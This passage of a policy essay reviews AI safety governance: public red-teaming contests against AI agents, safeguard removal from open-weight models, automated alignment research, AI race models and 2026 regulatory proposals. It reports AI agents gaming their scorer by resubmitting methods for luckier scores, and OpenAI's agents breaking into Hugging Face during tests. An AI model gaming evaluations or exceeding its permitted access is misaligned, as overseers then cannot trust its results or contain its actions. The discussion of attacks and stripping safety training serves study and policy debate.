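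The results fit poorly with the claim that open models become safer because more people examine them. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models, and open-weight models were generally among the more vulnerable. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Alibaba's open Qwen3 VL and 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. Open weights may not be the cause, because the companies also differ in money, staff and training methods, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did worst in the contest itself, is closed. But any help the open models had received from outsiders had not made up for those differences.

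The same experiment showed that different companies' models share weaknesses, which limits the protection gained from having many suppliers. The few attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

Contests can also help buyers. When an agent hides an attack from its user, the product has failed on safety, but the user may never find out and so has no reason to change supplier. A published comparison of models makes such failures visible. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped to analyse the data, suggests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that users could consult such comparisons when choosing a model. Frazier's safety-conscious buyers need this kind of information, and here they can get it without access to any model's weights.

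It is much harder to tell what developers changed as a result. After the follow-up, Gray Swan gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and gave the British and American institutes the full data. Dziemian and colleagues tried the 2,679 attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that had not been in the contest. The attacks worked 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had clearly made progress, but perhaps for reasons unrelated to the contest.

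Repairs have been easier to trace when developers worked directly with small teams of invited testers than in the two contests. UK AISI's staff sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI says it responded by changing its products, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers, the programs that screen what a model reads and writes. UK AISI also reports working with OpenAI and Anthropic to find dozens of weaknesses in biological safeguards. Having many testers helps to find faults, but only the developer of a closed model can fix them.

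Public contests have since become routine. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan ran the follow-up's format again several times between January and August 2026. The developer Reflection also says in the report that it is helping to sponsor a new public bounty. In October Gray Swan announced a $300,000 challenge, with what it called the largest prize pool yet. These contests do not require open weights, since contestants work through a website without knowing whose model they are attacking. In 2025 developers even entered models they had not yet released.

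### Research that needs the weights

Other safety research requires a model's weights, because a chat window does not let researchers examine the model's internal workings, retrain it freely or measure how well its safeguards survive alteration. Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour by retraining small open-weight models from Alibaba, Microsoft, Meta, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. The retrained models also behaved better on tests not used in the search, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. So researchers may be able to learn a good deal from small open models even if nobody publishes the weights of the most capable ones.

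Some experiments do require a frontier model. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early, unreleased version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and raised that version's score in a simulated behavioural audit to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. Only Anthropic, or someone it trusted with the weights, could have run this experiment. But access to such models need not be public. Zuckerberg himself proposes that laboratories give the government partly trained versions of new models before release, and embedded evaluators could receive similar access. Private access would still exclude contributions from people whom no company would have thought to invite.

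Open weights have also let researchers test how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards. Gade, Lermen and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* (2023) that they had undone the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities. Developers of open models therefore cannot rely on a model's refusals to stop a determined user.

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the beginning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on relevant text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with earlier kinds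 of protection. Filtering did not harm the models' unrelated abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for instance through a search tool.

Filtering has to happen before release, so it protects the public only if developers choose to do it or a law requires them to. It also suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out biological facts that few customers need, but can hardly leave out the ability to find software flaws, because defenders need it too.

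### Asking outsiders for ideas

An open call lets outsiders contribute methods as well as criticism. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, described a hacking contest for AI agents built by several teams in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025). The agent that Palisade's staff helped to run came second among the AI teams, so at least one other team got better results from AI. This matters for safety because an evaluator who relies on a single team may underestimate what a model can do.

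Chen and colleagues provide a much more detailed comparison, though their 28 human researchers were paid recruits rather than volunteers answering a public call. They had AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten alignment failures, which are ways a model departs from what its developers or users want, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate program. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours.

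The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test where 1 is perfect has closed half the gap to a perfect score, or 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the results of several tests with a geometric mean, which for two tests is the square root of their product. A method that scores 0.5 on one test and 0.08 on another gets 0.2, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.29. The geometric mean therefore favors methods that work on every test. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

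The human researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. At the study's rate of $4 an hour per agent, running five agents for that long would cost about $128, not counting the computing power for training, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

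The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues do not present it as a direct comparison. The people had to submit an idea without seeing any results, while the agents could test their methods and use the scores to improve them. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it is partly due to luck. A fairer test would let people revise their ideas too. Researchers at the leading laboratories might also have done better than these 28.

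Human ideas did not help the agents much either. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving the five agents five different human ideas made no difference. The argument for many contributors depends on a greater variety of people producing better solutions, but this study found no such benefit on problems with a clear score.

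Chen and colleagues did find signs that sharing helps. Without the forum where agents read one another's results, the agents achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement on sycophancy, down from 23.3%. Removing the initial review of published research lowered the figure from 29.4% to 20.7%. These results come from single runs, so the drops could be due to chance. If they hold up, they are better evidence for open publication than for having many contributors.

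If cheap agents can search for remedies, outsiders may be more useful for noticing problems that nobody has measured yet and for checking the agents' work. Chen and colleagues' method needs a reliable test for each failure. Agents sometimes cheated even when they had one, and monitors caught them doing so in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research has no such test. Automated researchers could then produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents detect, leaving developers confident in an unsafe system. More outside reviewers would help only if they could recognise the errors.

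### What a release adds to the danger

Open models can help attackers as well as researchers, but attackers already have search engines, textbooks and other AI models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed that analysts estimate marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds to what existed before. An analyst starts with a specific threat, such as break-ins at hospitals, and establishes how serious it already is and how well existing defences work. The analyst then looks for evidence that the open model makes the threat worse, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to existing research, they found too little evidence to say how large the marginal risk was.

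How much risk an open model adds depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose ten open models appear one after another, and each raises an amateur's chance of carrying out some attack by one percentage point. Each looks almost harmless compared with its predecessor, but together they raise the chance by ten points. The comparison with existing models is still sound for a single developer, because withholding a model achieves little if a rival has already published an equally capable one. But a regulator who could influence all ten releases would have to consider their combined effect.

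The lag behind closed models matters for the same reason. A closed model adds less to the baseline if its safeguards work, so the first open model to match it may add a lot. By Epoch AI's estimates, that happens about four to six months after the closed model appears, or somewhat later. Epoch AI's general index does not show whether the lag holds for hacking skills. If it does, then by about May 2027 anyone could download the abilities that Anthropic now restricts to verified buyers of Claude Mythos 5.2. Defenders could use the months in between to repair their systems, but only if they knew what was coming and could get the closed model to help them prepare.

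The Hugging Face break-in shows that restrictions can hurt defenders as well. According to The Straits Times, Hugging Face said it used a Chinese open-weight model in its defence because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. This is the best recent evidence that open weights can protect people who are not party to a sale. Developers of closed models could offer the same help by giving trusted defenders access in advance, as Anthropic does with Mythos, but a company under attack may not have time to apply, while it can use an open model already on its computers without asking anyone.

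Nobody can recall an open model, so testers need to find any dangers before release. But The Straits Times, citing two unnamed sources, reports that the Trump administration told developers in August 2026 that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests. Public contests could do some of this testing if developers entered their open models before publishing the weights. Some developers entered unreleased models in such contests in 2025.

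## The case that racing erodes safety and that rules must bind every developer

Customers, job applicants and public contests all give developers reasons to be careful, but a developer that fears losing a race may take large risks anyway. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how this could happen. The teams in the model would all prefer a safe outcome, and they cut corners only because a rival might otherwise finish first.

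### A race with one winner

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, equally likely to be any value between 0 and m. Each team also picks a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the precautions the losers took.

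A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The solution is a Nash equilibrium in which every team chooses the same safety level s and none would gain by being the only one to change. Each of the n teams then wins with probability 1/n.

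Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount d. Its chance of winning rises by d/m, because a small head start matters less when capabilities vary widely. Winning is worth s on average and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference between them is se. The team therefore gains d × se/m. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely, by d, to cause a disaster. That costs it d/n. At the equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/m = 1/n, which gives

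s = m/(ne)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so teams choose complete safety whenever m is at least n times e. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result.

With m = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless, while a small lead gained by cutting safety helps it just as much. With two teams and e = 0.5, both choose complete safety, so there is no risk.

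These results suggest three ways to make the race safer. Merging teams lowers n, and building trust or sharing discoveries lowers e. Funders can also raise m by favouring research in which skipping precautions saves little time.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

In this model, teams usually behave less safely when they know where they stand in the race. The table gives the risk of disaster for m = 1, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

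| Teams | e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

When every team knows every team's capability, the risk depends on the best team's lead over the second best, L. If the leader has safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by reducing its own safety to just below s − L. Winning is then worth about s − L to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), so it will hold back only if s is no greater than L/e. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader can keep a safety level of at most 0.2. When there are two teams and m = 1, the lead is less than 0.5 in three races out of four, so the leader usually has to cut back on safety. A team that knows nobody's capability has less reason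 to cut safety, because it cannot tell whether a small cut would decide the race.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise. But a weak team rarely wins in a larger field, so adding teams can lower the risk, although it usually raises it. With e = 0.5 and m = 6, the risk is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers knew almost nothing, since nobody could tell how hard AI would be to build. Developers in 2026 release new models every few weeks and can look up their rivals' scores, so the last column of the table probably describes them better. If so, laws that make companies publish how capable their unreleased models are might intensify the race. Publishing safety practices would not have this effect in the paper's model. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge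 that rivals who hide their abilities find it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

### Racing towards a bad outcome

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same total resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed.

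When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. An example with invented numbers shows why this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it if all goes well, but there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which every company loses 200. The winner can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, so every company would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a company that stays out can expect −80, which is worse than winning, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the gain.

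Whether limiting resources helps depends on the same critical number of companies. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are many companies, it also makes AGI more dangerous. When there are few, it makes AGI safer, because companies can put resources into safety as well as speed. A government that restricted computing power in a market with few developers could therefore delay AGI but make it riskier. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A government project that put safety first could also help, partly by encouraging private developers to be more cautious.

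### What one promise can achieve

According to the University of Chicago's account of the paper, a company can slow its rivals by convincingly committing to a slower, safer approach. Each company is hurrying partly because the others are, and a catastrophe would hurt all of them, whichever one caused it.

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss such promises, but their assumptions imply a similar result for two teams. With m = 1 and e = 1, suppose one team promises complete safety and the other believes it. The second team's best reply is to raise its safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The team that made the promise wins only a third of the time, but even its expected payoff rises, from 0.25 to 0.33, because its AI never fails.

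With five teams, the promise only lowers the risk from 80% to about 75%, because the other four still race each other, and the team that made the promise almost never wins. A rule that made all five choose complete safety would eliminate the risk without changing any team's chance of winning, and would raise each team's expected payoff from 0.04 to 0.2. Companies that oppose rules for themselves alone may therefore sincerely want rules for everyone. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point about AI executives who call for regulation, although critics suspect them of trying to keep newcomers out.

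Neither model measures how dangerous the real race is. Both assume an enormous prize for finishing first, but in practice the lead has changed often. If the loser of one round can try again, the pressure is weaker, and rivals who compete repeatedly may learn to hold back without a law. The models are most convincing if recursive self-improvement could give one company a lead that nobody can close. The comparison with a binding rule also assumes that an authority can tell how safe a system is, which is hard.

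### From cooperation to binding rules

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. They also looked for ways to help the industry cooperate. By 2026, the head of a leading developer was asking for laws.

Anthropic had campaigned mainly for disclosure laws until then. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take. Detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, while disclosure would provide evidence for better rules later. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, proved so good at hacking that it threatened banks and critical infrastructure.

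He now compares frontier models to aircraft, which cannot legally carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration has approved their design. Under his June proposal, qualified outsiders would test each powerful model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release, but only over these risks and with protections against political favouritism.

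The proposal would bind only large developers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This spares small companies that pose little danger, but it would also exempt a company that built a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic therefore suggests reviewing the thresholds every year and eventually replacing the computing threshold with a measure of what models can do.

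### Embedded evaluators

The aircraft comparison concentrates on finished products. In September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, Amodei proposed regulating how companies develop models as well. His essay links to the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. He would first place embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, then have democratic countries and their companies coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and finally try to include authoritarian governments.

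Embedded evaluators would come from independent organisations such as METR, which tests AI models. They would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator working inside the company might notice a skipped security check that an outside tester, who receives the finished model for a week, cannot see.

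They could also make promises more believable. In the models, a promise to be careful slows a rival only if the rival believes it. OpenAI has no way to inspect Anthropic's training runs, and Anthropic would probably not allow a competitor to do so. An evaluator that both companies trusted could confirm that each was keeping its promises without revealing how its AI systems work.

The companies' need for secrecy also limits what evaluators can see. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that even well-meaning companies find full access expensive and awkward because they have intellectual property to protect. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill can do little if the company refuses access. Amodei now wants a law to require access, which would give evaluators a legal basis for demanding it.

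### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for legislation covering companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

1. Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before they start training it and before they use it internally, as well as before release. They would have to make serious incidents public.
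2. A government body, or private organisations with its approval, would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A developer with a much more capable new model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
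5. A model that reached a certain level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security. If it did not, the authorities could stop its training or deployment.

The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A wait of 60 to 90 days at each step would allow no more than about four to six steps a year, however quickly AI learns to build its successors. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Narrow exceptions would let developers use the new model for safety work during the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself and has postponed its next large training run.

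Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, considers these waiting periods far too short. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, he told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". He is partly right, because six steps a year could still be very fast if each were large. The agency could lengthen the wait, but it would first have to recognise the danger and then withstand pressure from companies worth more than a trillion dollars.

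For the fifth principle, Amodei also considered a limit on the computing power that companies devote to making models more capable. He prefers standards tied to capability, with the agency setting the thresholds. One reason to agree with him is Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result that limiting resources can reduce safety when there are only a few companies. But a capability standard is harder to enforce than a limit on computing power, because an inspector can count chips, whereas measuring a dangerous ability requires good tests and a model that does not hide what it can do.

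Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but doubts that risk reports and audits will have enough force. He thinks a company such as Meta or SpaceXAI could easily satisfy a reporting requirement without becoming any safer. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate policy of its own. Legislators can require a report much more easily than they can define an adequate one.

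### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed in September that developers needed to pace the frontier, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Altman also worried about a single company or country gaining extraordinary power. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said OpenAI now prepares a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before training runs it expects to make a model much more capable.

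A few hours after Amodei published his principles, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose a limit on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before crossing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Their proposal goes further than Amodei's principles, which would let capabilities grow without limit as long as safety kept up.

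They also defend competition. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes their hope for a market "in which many companies can succeed". They want shared standards so that careful companies do not fall behind. OpenAI took that risk in September when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

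OpenAI proposes to set the thresholds using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model has a perplexity of 10 if the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the pieces of text that come next is one in ten. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its progress. At the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what its models do.

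Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a basis for rules. The figure depends on which text the model reads and how the developer divides it into pieces, so different laboratories' results are hard to compare. It also misses improvements from letting a model reason step by step before it answers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges both problems, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. A company could also keep its model's perplexity from falling to a regulatory threshold and still make the model much more capable by giving it longer to reason.

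### A ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think slowing down is not enough. Sanders said that when you are racing towards a cliff, "You hit the brakes." In September the two introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal regulations were in place.

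Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, give a reason to distrust anything less than a halt. According to Common Dreams, they argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so an authority that approves models one by one will inevitably make mistakes and let companies continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". This objection applies to Amodei's second and fifth principles and to OpenAI's system of thresholds.

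A general pause avoids the problem because nobody has to judge individual models. The permanent ban only partly avoids it, because AI already outperforms people at some intellectual tasks and somebody would have to decide when a system had surpassed them overall. A ban would also give up benefits that Amodei considers enormous, especially in medicine. How much that loss matters depends on whether careful development could deliver the same benefits safely. Amodei believes it could, but the bill's sponsors doubt it.

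### Who would enforce the limits

The proposals differ most over enforcement. Amodei wants Congress to give an agency the power to stop a company. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas. Courts could still make a company pay for harm it caused through carelessness, even if it had obeyed the rules. This arrangement has several enforcers, so the public would still have some protection if the federal agency were weak.

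Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of these ideas but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the one federal bill its lobbyists have supported would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. UA.News reports that a leading Anthropic lobbyist later promised to revise the draft, including the part about state laws.

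Altman and Brockman do not say what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the shared standards. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published three years earlier, was more specific. It proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful projects and restrict how companies deployed them. It also suggested that developers might agree on a maximum annual rate of progress, backed by such an organisation.

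The two companies also disagree about what they can do without a law. Amodei says that some forms of coordination on pace are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because of antitrust law. Altman said in September that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before assuring the public that they are acting responsibly, although he would welcome a federal framework. Each company can admit evaluators and prepare safety cases by itself, but a joint promise to slow down would still be voluntary.

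No proposal has an obvious international enforcer. Altman thinks his company most clearly needs government help with international coordination, but neither the US nor the Chinese government seemed eager to slow down in September. Alberto, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, though a hotline cannot stop a training run.

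Amodei's main argument against a pause is that if only American companies stopped, authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, so American developers could wait 90 days once and still be ahead. But the wait would recur with each generation of models and could gradually use up the lead. Amodei wants to preserve the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Mowshowitz thinks it is already large enough for reasonable precautions, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. The fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first is no argument against such a pause, so to oppose it Amodei would have to rely on his other two reasons, AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely.

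## The case that regulation would fail or reduce safety

Someone can agree that racing is dangerous and still oppose rules to restrain it. Regulators may end up serving the companies they oversee, and a rule that slows careful developers at home may help careless ones abroad. The venture capitalist David Sacks has made both arguments. He was the White House AI and cryptocurrency czar until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

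### Capture

Regulatory capture is when rules come to serve the firms they regulate, often by keeping newcomers out. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

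The charge can be true even if Anthropic is sincere, because a company can fear its own technology and still profit from rules that only a rich company can afford to follow. A rich company can pay for lawyers and outside testers and wait months for approval, while a start-up might run out of money waiting. If the company also helps design the tests, it is unlikely to fail them.

In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposed "FINRA for AI", named after the body through which American brokerages regulate themselves. He said it would really be a government agency that approved models before release, and called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's partisan article *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him at length. A month later Vice President JD Vance said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse"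 when frontier companies begged the government to regulate them. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* points out that he did not name the companies or explain what they hoped to gain.

The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture usually works slowly and out of sight. If he is right, a company seeking a friendly regulator would do better to lobby quietly over obscure details than to warn voters that its product might kill them. But Anthropic also lobbies quietly. It spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

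A second reply is that most of the proposed rules exempt small firms. Anthropic's June framework applies only to very large developers. A draft bill that two House members published in June 2026 puts its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would have no direct duties under either.

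These thresholds give less protection to a newcomer that could challenge OpenAI. It would probably have to spend more than $1 billion a year on research, which is enough for Anthropic's framework to cover it before it had many customers. The House draft would exempt it until its revenue grew. But a company with that much money could build a model as dangerous as OpenAI's, so exempting it would remove safeguards for the public as well as a barrier to competition.

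### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. The draft would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of disaster, meaning losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The draft would also override some state laws, including some of California's, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

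Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would require officials to persuade a judge that a disaster was about to happen. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused damage on that scale, so officials would have no precedent to cite. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, adds that they would have to show that no alternative would prevent the disaster, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. He thinks the bill would leave the public less protected than existing law does. Thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him and several other critics who want stronger rules.

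Sacks fears that Anthropic wants heavy rules that would crush start-ups. The draft instead supports the charge made by Calvin and the other critics, who see a large developer trying to replace stronger state laws with a weaker federal one. Both would be regulatory capture, but only the second would reduce Anthropic's own obligations.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft bill did not include everything the company wanted. He said that some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing AI legislation that does not also limit regulation, and that the draft preserves the states' common law on liability. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Cimino promised to revise the part about state laws.

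Charlie Bullock, the legal researcher who doubts that Anthropic will fight for strong rules, suggests a more innocent motive for the weak blocking power, which is the fear that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a stronger one. Anthropic has some reason to worry about this. According to CNA, the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

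Suspicion of Anthropic can also be a reason for more public control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and questions whether the industry should police itself at all. On this view, legislators should remedy capture by writing the rules themselves instead of letting the companies choose them.

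### Slowing down without a law

When Amodei and Altman called for pacing in September, Sacks told them to "go ahead". He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow AI down by slowing themselves down. In his view, they need neither an approval process nor an exemption from antitrust law, which he thinks they would use to form a cartel. He said they already have commercial reasons for caution, because customers dislike unpredictable agents and a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to huge lawsuits. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post.

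His argument depends on only two companies being serious competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, one team's believable promise of complete safety greatly reduces the risk of disaster when there are two teams, but barely changes it when there are five. Google is also at the frontier, and several other developers are within months of it, so the real race probably has more than two serious competitors.

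The promise also has to be believable. Sacks objects that METR, the evaluator Amodei named, has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. That is a good reason to want a more independent evaluator, but it does not make an unchecked promise more convincing. Bullock criticises Anthropic's draft for letting evaluators work without a government licence. The laboratories would choose and pay the evaluators, who would therefore compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This competition would reduce safety unless a regulator set a minimum standard.

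Sacks's preferred remedy, product liability, is itself a binding rule. Constantin reports that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software, which means a victim need not prove the developer was careless. Even strict liability cannot make a developer pay in full for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

### What a privacy law did to small firms

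When the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018, economists could measure what happens when a costly new rule applies to both large and small firms. Much of the compliance cost is fixed. A company needs similar legal advice whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so the cost per customer is much higher for a small company.

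In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg counted the technology suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites' use of these suppliers for EU residents fell by 15%. Sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. A common index of concentration adds the squares of the firms' market shares. If three firms with 50%, 30% and 20% of a market moved to 60%, 25% and 15%, this index would also rise by 17%, from 0.38 to 0.445.

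App developers seem to have suffered more. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store to estimate that the law drove out about a third of available apps and halved the number of new ones.

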